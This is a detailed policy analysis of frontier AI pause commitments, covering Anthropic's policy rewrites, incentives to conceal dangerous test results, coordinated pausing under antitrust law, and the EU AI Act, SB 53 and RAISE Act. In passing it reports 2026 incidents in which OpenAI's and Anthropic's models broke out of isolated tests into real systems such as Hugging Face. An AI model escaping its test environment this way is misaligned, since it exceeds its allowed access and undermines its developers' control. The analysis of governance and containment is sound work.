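In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz agrees with another writer, aysja, that if Anthropic doesn't trust itself to accurately measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed, though gracefully, because the company noticed. Karnofsky would reply that he saw pressure but no unreasonable decisions. His testimony is valuable because it embarrasses his employer, but it also supported the policy change he was advocating, so it wasn't wholly against his interests.

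### Thin tests and moving thresholds

Several cases fit the theory that developers avoid findings that would burden them, although none proves why the company acted as it did. Under its 2025 policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. According to Williams and Freund, the February 2026 rewrite removed both the threshold and the commitment. The new threshold may be a better measure of danger, but the change also meant that Anthropic no longer had to do a difficult task.

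An earlier dispute concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy specified the capability thresholds for ASL-4 but left the safeguard details for later. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized the company for releasing the model anyway. A reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its promise, since it had never determined that Opus 4 had passed the ASL-3 threshold. If a promise depends on a formal finding, a company can adopt protections as a precaution and still avoid the other duties the finding would trigger.

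Testing has been limited at other developers too. The Future of Life Institute covered seven developers in 2025 and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. Information has also reached the public late. METR's account of how unsure Anthropic was about its August estimate of research speed came out only in November.

There are innocent explanations for all of this. Uplift trials are slow and expensive, and fast-moving companies make mistakes. OpenAI's underestimate led to costly delays, so it is unlikely to have served the company's interests. The cases show that developers sometimes don't know enough about their models or don't tell the public everything they know, but not how much of this is due to a wish to avoid a pause.

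Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, predicts that if developers had to halt whenever they could not show that a model was safe, they would have less reason to release models or to run them on tasks where the models might do something harmful, such as cybersecurity tests. People would then know less about what the best models can do, and might feel safer than they should. The incidents of 2026 give this argument some support, because several of them happened during such tests, and a company that had run fewer tests would have had fewer incidents to report. But both OpenAI and Anthropic investigated their incidents and continued testing with better isolation, so developers do not always respond to incidents by testing less.

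### When concealment pays

An invented developer has an annual turnover of $30 billion. Its tests show that a new model has crossed a capability threshold, and its protections need six more weeks. The pause would cost $600 million. If the developer hides the result and a regulator finds out, it must pay 3 percent of its turnover, the European Union's maximum for breaches of its rules on general-purpose AI. That comes to $900 million. If money is all that matters, the developer will hide the result when:

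**Chance of being caught × fine < cost of the pause**

The two sides are equal when the chance of being caught is 600 ÷ 900, or two thirds, so a regulator would have to catch more than two out of three such companies before honesty became cheaper. That would be hard when the evidence may be a single test result on the company's own computers.

Suppose the developer starts with a 25 percent chance of being caught. Whistleblower protection doubles that to 50 percent. Outside testing independently detects half the cases that would otherwise stay hidden.

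| Situation | Chance of being caught | Expected fine | Cost of the pause | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | $225 million | $600 million | Concealment, by $375 million |
| Whistleblower protection | 50% | $450 million | $600 million | Concealment, by $150 million |
| Outside testing | 62.5% | $562.5 million | $600 million | Concealment, by $37.5 million |
| Both measures | 75% | $675 million | $600 million | Honesty, by $75 million |
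| Fine raised to 10% of turnover | 25% | $750 million | $600 million | Honesty, by $150 million |
| Pause shortened to two weeks | 25% | $225 million | $200 million | Honesty, by $25 million |

Neither outside testing nor whistleblower protection is enough alone in this example, but together they raise the chance of detection above two thirds. A fine of 10 percent lowers the break-even point to 20 percent, which makes honesty cheaper even at the original chance of detection. Shortening the pause to two weeks instead lowers the break-even point to about 22 percent. Spending early to prepare safeguards can therefore make a developer more honest as well as better protected.

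The calculation assumes that a developer caught hiding a result pays the fine but avoids the pause. If the regulator also makes it pause, being caught costs $1.5 billion and the break-even chance of being caught falls to 40 percent. Whistleblower protection alone would then be enough. But the 3 percent fine is a maximum. If the developer expects a fine of only $500 million and no pause, hiding the result costs less than pausing, even if the developer is certain to be caught.

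Lawsuits could add to the expected cost of concealment. If concealment added a 5 percent chance of a $10 billion judgment, that cost would rise by $500 million, enough to make honesty cheaper at the starting point. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI laws should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm they cause through carelessness, and that obeying those laws should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz calls liability vital but thinks it is not enough alone, partly because a company cannot pay more than it owns, so any damage beyond that amount does not increase the penalty.

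The example covers only financial incentives. Executives also care about their reputations, their employees and the people their models might hurt, and most developers would probably not commit fraud just because it was profitable. But weak testing is easier to justify than fraud, and it may not break any law.

### Avoiding the test

A developer can be fined for concealing a test result only if it ran the test. Raising the fine can therefore make testing less attractive.

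The burden of proof can reverse this incentive. Suppose the same developer thinks a thorough test has an even chance of showing that its model is above the threshold. If the rule applies only to proven danger, testing and reporting honestly costs an expected $300 million in delay, while skipping the test costs nothing. If the developer must pause unless it can rule the danger out, skipping the test costs the full $600 million. Testing then offers an even chance of avoiding that cost, so the test is worth $300 million to the developer.

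This is a strong argument for precautionary triggers. But it depends on the test giving a clear answer, and biological tests often do not. A developer that must rule out danger also benefits from weak elicitation, so outsiders need to check how hard the testers tried as well as the model's score. Karnofsky's experience under Anthropic's old policy suggests that a precautionary trigger also does not remove the pressure on assessors if the pause could last for years.

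Westover also objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a highly capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while facing strong pressure to let development continue. They might give official approval to dangerous models, and the company would then carry on as before. This problem is serious for the most capable models but less so for narrower questions, such as whether testers with a set amount of time can get a model to help with a bioweapon.

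### Mandatory tests that developers cannot easily game

If the law required outside testing, a developer could no longer avoid a finding by not testing. Amodei proposes that companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and that government agencies, or organizations those agencies license, also test the models. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over whether to block particular models, given the state of risk assessment.

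Companies can benefit from gaming a test even when it is compulsory. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) argues that ordinary statistical tests ignore the incentives of the companies taking them, so companies that break the rules often still have a reason to try to pass. Ideally, the test would deter those companies from entering the market at all.

Suppose that passing the test is worth $1 billion to a developer, taking it costs $10 million, and a model with inadequate safeguards has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. Testing such a model gains the developer $40 million on average, so it has a financial reason to try even though the model will probably fail. If failing also cost $50 million, the same attempt would lose $7.5 million on average. A developer with good safeguards and a 95 percent chance of passing would still gain about $938 million, so the charge would deter bad attempts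 with little effect on good ones. Unlimited free retests would undo much of this deterrent, because a developer could keep trying until it got lucky.

Which company has to meet the standard also matters. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist firm that adapts its technology. In one example, a weak safety requirement that applied only to the specialist made the final product less safe than no requirement. A rule that required testing only by firms selling finished products could have the same effect if it led the original developer to leave safety work to them.

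### Rewards for disclosure

Regulators could also reward developers for reporting danger. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a laboratory that can publish proof of a danger so that others can defend against it. The warning doesn't directly reveal the laboratory's progress, but a rival may guess that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own work. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold such findings more often.

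The following invented numbers show how Ding's model works. A rival's acceleration costs an advanced laboratory 3 units and a less advanced one 1 unit. Preparing a warning costs anything from 0 to 8 units, with every value equally likely. Advanced laboratories make 60 percent of the danger findings, and the rival gains from speeding up only if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that the laboratory is advanced. The model then gives these results for two levels of benefit from warning:

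| Outcome | Benefit of 2 units | Benefit of 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratory publishes its finding | 9% | 17% |
| Less advanced laboratory publishes its finding | 20% | 39% |
| Rival speeds up after a warning | 43% | 87% |
| A danger finding ends with the rival speeding up | 6% | 23% |

Doubling the reward for warning doubles the number of warnings but quadruples how often the rival speeds up. A higher reward encourages more of the advanced laboratories to warn, which by itself would make each warning a stronger sign of progress. But the rival responds by speeding up more often, and this discourages just enough advanced laboratories to keep the mix of those that warn the same. A regulator that counted the warnings and checked their accuracy would think the reward was working and would not notice that the rival was speeding up more often.

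Ding finds that a confidential reporting channel can help. Some advanced laboratories use it instead of warning publicly, and the rival then speeds up after fewer of the public warnings. Paying laboratories to warn is riskier. If a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would also hurt it, its willingness to warn despite the disadvantages shows that the warning reduces the overall risk. A payment removes that assurance. In the model, a payment reduces the risk of accidents only if the laboratory itself would lose little in one, and even then the payment should be capped.

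The model leaves out the losses a required pause would cause laboratories, which would give them another reason to stay silent. Its main prediction is also untested. Ding notes that we cannot tell from public records whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release schedule. If missing safeguards can trigger a pause, it is probably safer to reward a company with a lower fine when it promptly and confidentially reports its own mistake to a regulator.

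### Separating the finding from the penalty

Anthropic chose a different remedy in 2026, removing most of the automatic consequences of crossing a threshold and promising to publish Risk Reports and a list of safety goals. Karnofsky expects honest reports to be easier to write when a worrying conclusion no longer forces the company to stop. The dispute over Anthropic's August report suggests that this helps only partly. The company had already withdrawn its general pause commitment, yet its public account was still more reassuring than its private one.

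This remedy also removes some of the pressure to build safeguards, and Karnofsky is not certain that public goals will replace it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or spending for those goals. This commitment would apply whatever the tests found, and a developer that has to pay for protections anyway has less to gain from denying that its model needs them.

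## What happens when competitors do not pause

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026 mainly because its competitors might not pause. Its policy had allowed for that possibility since 2023, though at first only in an emergency.

### The escape clauses

In its earlier policy, which Williams and Freund quote, Anthropic committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy always had an escape clause.

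METR recommended an exception to pausing from the start, in a passage that Karnofsky reprints in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A developer could continue if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

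Anthropic's 2023 clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help defend against it. The 2024 clause was much broader. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass one of its capability thresholds without equivalent protections, and would then press the US government to regulate. Competitors often have weaker safeguards, so Anthropic could have used this exception in ordinary competition.

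OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

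### The argument against stopping alone

In the February rewrite, Anthropic argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor quoted an executive saying more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

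Anthropic had also hoped in 2023 that governments would be ready to help by the time its models reached the higher thresholds. Governments acted slowly, and with ambiguous test results, the company had a weak case for demanding more. Karnofsky expects a long period in which developers can no longer show that their models are safe but cannot convince others that the models are dangerous. He thinks a company that paused alone during that period would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

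The new policy needs no general escape clause, because it only recommends SL4 security and drops the general pause commitment. If Anthropic judges the industry's risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The policy keeps METR's idea of an open admission but doesn't require the company to exhaust its other remedies first.

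### Does a lone pause reduce risk?

Suppose that releasing a model with full protections adds 1 point of catastrophic risk, releasing one with partial protections adds 2, and releasing one with no protections adds 4. A developer with partial protections must decide whether to release its model or pause. Its rival has no protections. The total risk is:

| | Rival releases | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
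| Developer releases | 6 | 2 |
| Developer pauses | 4 | 0 |

The developer's pause removes 2 points of risk whatever the rival does. If the rival releases its model, pausing is worse overall only if the developer's lost influence later adds more than 2 points.

Anthropic's argument depends on this premise, and nobody has measured the effect. If a pause has only a 10 percent chance of making the developer lose its influence, that loss would have to add more than 20 points, as much as five unprotected releases. Someone could still find this plausible if they expect later models to be far more dangerous and think a careful developer at the frontier would make a large difference then.

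The developer's risks may also overlap with the rival's. A terrorist who can already use the rival's unprotected model gains little from a partly protected one. If half of the developer's 2 points of risk duplicates a danger the rival has already created, pausing removes only 1 point. This overlap does not apply to accidents inside the company, because a rival's carelessness does not make the developer's own model less likely to escape from a test.

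Whether OpenAI's clause allows weaker safeguards also depends on how the risks combine. If they add up, moving from full to partial protection when a rival releases an unprotected model raises the total risk from 5 to 6, which the clause's condition about overall risk should forbid. The condition might allow the change if attackers could already get everything they wanted from the rival's model.

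There is some evidence that a company needs to stay near the frontier of AI development to have influence. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but by contrast, no developer paused. Karnofsky adds that the leader in a race is often the most credible party to propose a draw.

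However, Anthropic gained that early influence by accepting a restriction, which also suggests that restraint can lead others to follow. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled danger and could have prompted action on the collective problem. Karnofsky agrees that this could be true in some circumstances, but does not think Anthropic should commit to a pause in advance.

A careful company at the front may also speed up the race. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, as the core business plan in Anthropic's October prospectus. By his reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked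 the company for pursuing it. If these critics are right, the later risk might fall instead of rise if Anthropic lost some of its influence.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work for weeks and remained leading developers, which suggests that a developer loses little influence by pausing briefly. These holds do not show whether the same is true of the pauses Karnofsky was worried about, which might last for years.

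### The promises that remain

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy still contains two promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A third promise requires Anthropic to make an effort, but not necessarily to delay.

| Situation | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Until it has that argument or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
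| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can argue convincingly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Until it does so |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

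The table omits the most worrying case, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Neither promise to delay then applies, however weak Anthropic's own safeguards are. One such competitor is enough, because the second promise applies only if all competitors are careful. If four competitors each had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four would meet it would be only about 41 percent.

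Anthropic also has no duty to delay if it doesn't know what competitors are doing, because both promises require positive evidence about them. Karnofsky concedes that it is very hard to learn about competitors' safeguards, or even about the abilities of models they use only internally. He thinks a stricter rule could force Anthropic into a costly pause that nobody considers a good idea. He describes the appendix as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and expects it to do little good or harm as written.

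In other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" but does not promise to.

### A broken promise or an honest correction?

Williams and Freund, of the research organization GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite. They feared that without the commitment Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and honored it, it might have fallen behind. If it had instead used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. They preferred that it drop the commitment openly and publish more about its risks. They were also less troubled because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

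Anthropic's own logic should lead it to push harder for regulation. If only collective action can solve the problem, a company that withdraws its own commitment has a stronger duty to seek rules for everyone.

Other critics care more about what people had been led to believe. The first commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. The commenter accepts that the text always allowed revisions, but remembers people being dismissed and insulted for predicting one. The commenter had also predicted that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them, which is roughly what happened. Mowshowitz agrees that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

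Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment, but he objects to treating every loosening of a policy as dishonorable. He also argues that waiting until the last moment would have been worse, because other companies would have learned that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

The charge that Anthropic broke a promise is stronger against what employees reportedly told people than against the written policy. Karnofsky's defense is mostly about whether Anthropic should have kept the commitment once it doubted that it could, not whether it broke a promise. An honest, weaker policy can be better than a promise nobody will keep, but Anthropic may still have been wrong to let people rely on the promise.

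In February, Karnofsky did not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Six months later, OpenAI held Astra back for 27 days, partly because of its framework. His prediction was wrong if a 27-day delay counts as significant.

### The November 2026 declaration

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its stock offering prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. An earlier amendment had warned only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the successive versions of the prospectus and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

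Anthropic based its finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic had written that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling in the pace of AI progress whether Anthropic has already observed it or only expects it.

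Outsiders cannot check the forecast. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic had also kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

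The declaration probably did not trigger either promise to delay. Appendix A applies to highly capable models, and Anthropic had not identified one. The first promise also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the forecast might have been enough if the expected models were close. But Anthropic would also have needed clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, and Amodei wrote that same month that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. The second promise required strong evidence that every relevant competitor could show its risks were contained, and Anthropic announced no such finding.

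In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The plans its policy sets out for that threshold do not require a halt. Anthropic still listed the July policy as current on December 2. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delays Amodei announced on November 30 were voluntary, including the 14-day wait, which he said could grow over time.

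Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a similar finding could well have required a pause, because the company was not ready to protect its weights against state-backed thieves. The declaration is therefore some evidence for Karnofsky's view that companies admit danger more readily when doing so does not force them to stop. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and American law requires companies to disclose important risks to investors.

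### Pausing together

If both developers in the example paused, the risk during the pause would fall to 0 instead of 4. Felstead summarizes a scheme for this that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers are told and pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once they meet set safety thresholds.

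The scheme could be voluntary, enforced only by public pressure. Developers could instead sign an agreement with one another, or each could sign a contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses.

The stronger versions of coordinated pausing could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons. Felstead warns that courts might treat a formal pausing agreement this way, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Separate contracts with an auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A voluntary pause is legally safest because it involves no agreement, but without an agreement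 no developer can count on the others to join.

A safety justification for the pause might not hold up in court. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a developer's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who need not follow federal enforcement policy. Felstead suggests that federal agencies issue guidance on when safety agreements deserve a full hearing. A law requiring the pause would largely remove the problem, because obeying a legal requirement is not a conspiracy.

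The developers would also have to know that their rivals had stopped. They could see whether a rival had released a model, but not what was running in its data centers. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic offered to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, called this "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

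Many people in the industry want such a mechanism. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing view among American AI leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk starting one alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by carrying on while the other stops, but both would rather stop together than race. A verified agreement can solve that problem. Karnofsky doubts that the industry fits this description, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. If those companies would rather race than have everyone stop, they will not agree to stop, and somebody would have to compel them.

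A pause that depends on safeguards is also harder to verify than a complete halt, because inspectors must do more than establish whether work has stopped. They must also decide whether a company that is still working has adequate protections, and its rivals would have a commercial interest in that decision.

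## Laws in force that tie development or release to safeguards

Laws can bind companies that would not stop voluntarily. The European Union (EU), California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, although New York's does not take effect until January 1, 2027. None of these laws explicitly orders developers to stop work when required protections are missing. The EU comes closest, through a voluntary code whose signatories promise not to proceed while a model's risks are unacceptable. The California and New York laws require large developers to write their own safety rules and follow them.

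### From risk assessment to a decision in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under *Article 55*, the developer must test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not specify what a developer must do if it fails to meet these duties.

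The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how a developer assesses its model's systemic risks. The developer first identifies the risks, and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, drawing out its capabilities at least as well as a likely attacker could, and estimates how likely and severe each harm is.

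Next, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. For the four listed risks, it must have defined measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests fail to bring out the model's full capabilities, the model later improves, or attackers get around the safeguards.

The developer may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or it is foreseeable that they soon will be, the developer must correct this before continuing. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add protections, and repeat the whole assessment.

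This is close to a safeguard-conditioned pause. The tiers serve as capability thresholds, and developers must describe in advance, at a high level, which protections each tier will require. They can resume once a new assessment finds the risk acceptable. They must also estimate when they will reach the next tier, which should help them start on its protections early. However, developers write the tiers and acceptance criteria themselves, and the decision depends on the risk that remains after protections, as in the Seoul commitments. A developer with missing safeguards could therefore still argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

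The code is also more specific about release than about training. Its general rule covers development, but the restrictions it lists all concern a model's availability on the market, and none mentions suspending a training run.

### The security goal

To secure model weights, developers must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their measures should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects given what its models can do now or will soon be able to do. Developers must explain how far their measures align with standards such as RAND's, but the code does not require a particular RAND security level.

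Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes sophisticated insiders, which the code does not clearly forbid. A developer's security goal must cover insiders, but the developer chooses how skilled an insider to plan for. Even with a low goal, it must still show that the risk of theft is acceptable.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a developer to encrypt its models' weights, keep a register of every device that stores them, check the backgrounds of anyone who could access them, and have its defenses attacked in frequent tests. It may substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose, and may phase measures in as its models become more capable. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

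### A voluntary code under a binding law

The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, though following it is not conclusive proof. Other developers must convince the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. A signatory that continued despite an unacceptable risk would break the code, which is not automatically illegal, but it would lose its easiest defense and have to explain how it had met the Act's requirements in some other way.

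Developers do not need approval before release, so they still decide whether to halt. By the time the model goes on sale, they must send a report justifying their decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it thinks the developer is acting in good faith and has already sent an interim version. It may therefore learn the reasons only once customers have the model. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, but a developer may go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified. It must then take the added uncertainty into account.

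### What the Commission can order and fine

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules in full. It can demand documents and access models to evaluate them. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can request new safeguards if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk.

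The European Commission can fine a developer for ignoring one of these requests. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer can also be fined for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act, giving the Commission misleading information or refusing it access to a model. The Commission must first give the company a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

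Article 93 does not mention stopping training or internal use. The Commission might argue that a request for safeguards can include a pause in training, but its express power to stop a provider covers only making a model available on the market.

The same article contains a less obvious route to a binding pause. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with a developer, and if the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. A company that offered to withhold a model until its security was ready could thus be legally bound to do so. That condition would be specific to the model, so it would be easier to check than a general requirement for acceptable risk.

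The office's capacity may limit how often it uses these powers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit alone. They expected the systemic-risk rules to apply to only 5 to 15 developers, so a unit of 100 could have followed each one closely.

### Whether the Act covers models before release

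*Article 2* of the European Union's AI Act excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The summer 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models all happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to them.

There are also good arguments that the EU AI Act covers development before release. Article 55 requires developers to address risks from a model's development, which would mean little if the Act ignored everything before release. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission counts a model's life from its first large pre-training run, and that the risk and security duties last throughout that life. One way to reconcile the texts is to read the duties as applying only once a developer puts a model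 on the European market, but then covering the model's earlier development too. Under that reading, a model that never reaches the market would not be covered.

Internal use might also count as reaching the market. The Commission treats it that way if a developer needs the model internally to provide a product or service to others, or if the use affects people's rights in the EU. Apollo Research argues more broadly that the Act applies once a developer deploys a system internally, and that only the training and experiments before that are exempt. Under that reading, a company whose staff used a dangerous model could not avoid the Act by keeping it from customers.

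The exception for real-world testing does not clearly cover the 2026 incidents. The models affected real companies, but the developers had meant to keep the tests isolated, and the Act uses that term for deliberate trials outside a laboratory. MLex (2026) reported that the incidents had led lawmakers and lawyers to ask whether the EU should update the law.

The Commission is testing how far its powers reach. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the office asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on December 6 that the Commission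 was still studying the replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January. People familiar with the matter thought the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

Only the Court of Justice can settle with authority whether the exclusion covers all work before release. If it does, a signatory's promise to stop unsafe development has little legal backing until the model is on the market, and the EU's rule mostly restricts release. If the Commission's broader reading of the rule prevails, a developer could be fined for continuing to train or test a model it could not contain.

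### What California and New York require

California's legislature passed a narrower law, SB 53, after the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and said it focused on transparency. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that reached the same dangerous abilities with less computing power would not have these duties.

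Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards, and protects unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also describe how the developer considers whether its safeguards are adequate when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. These rules do not require the developer to choose a particular threshold or level of security, or to stop if its safeguards are inadequate. The developer must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model.

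The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. She signed it on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and the final text of March 2026 dropped that prohibition. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the final act closely tracks California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act also does not require third-party audits and sets lower fines than the original proposal.

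| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Must publish | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same |
| Must follow its own framework | Yes | Yes |
| Must report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
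| Enforced by | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Must halt if safeguards are missing | Only if its own framework requires it | Only if its own framework requires it |

### When a company's own policy becomes a legal duty

Without a law like SB 53, a developer that breaks its published pause rule mainly risks its reputation. SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its framework and lets the Attorney General sue if it does not. If the framework commits the developer to stop training until its security meets a stated level, continuing to train below that level is a violation. The state has to prove only what the developer promised, what protections it had, and that it kept training, not that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed.

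The law also prohibits materially false statements about following the framework, so hiding the gap could be a second violation. California protects certain employees who report violations, so the state is more likely to learn when a developer should have paused but didn't.

This works only if the promise is definite. A court could enforce a commitment to halt "until two people must approve every access to the weights", but could do little with a promise to "strongly consider pausing", Anthropic's wording for most cases in its July 2026 policy. Companies can also publish a separate legal compliance document that is narrower than their main policy, as OpenAI has done. The main policy's stricter promises may then remain voluntary, although misleading the public about them could still be illegal.

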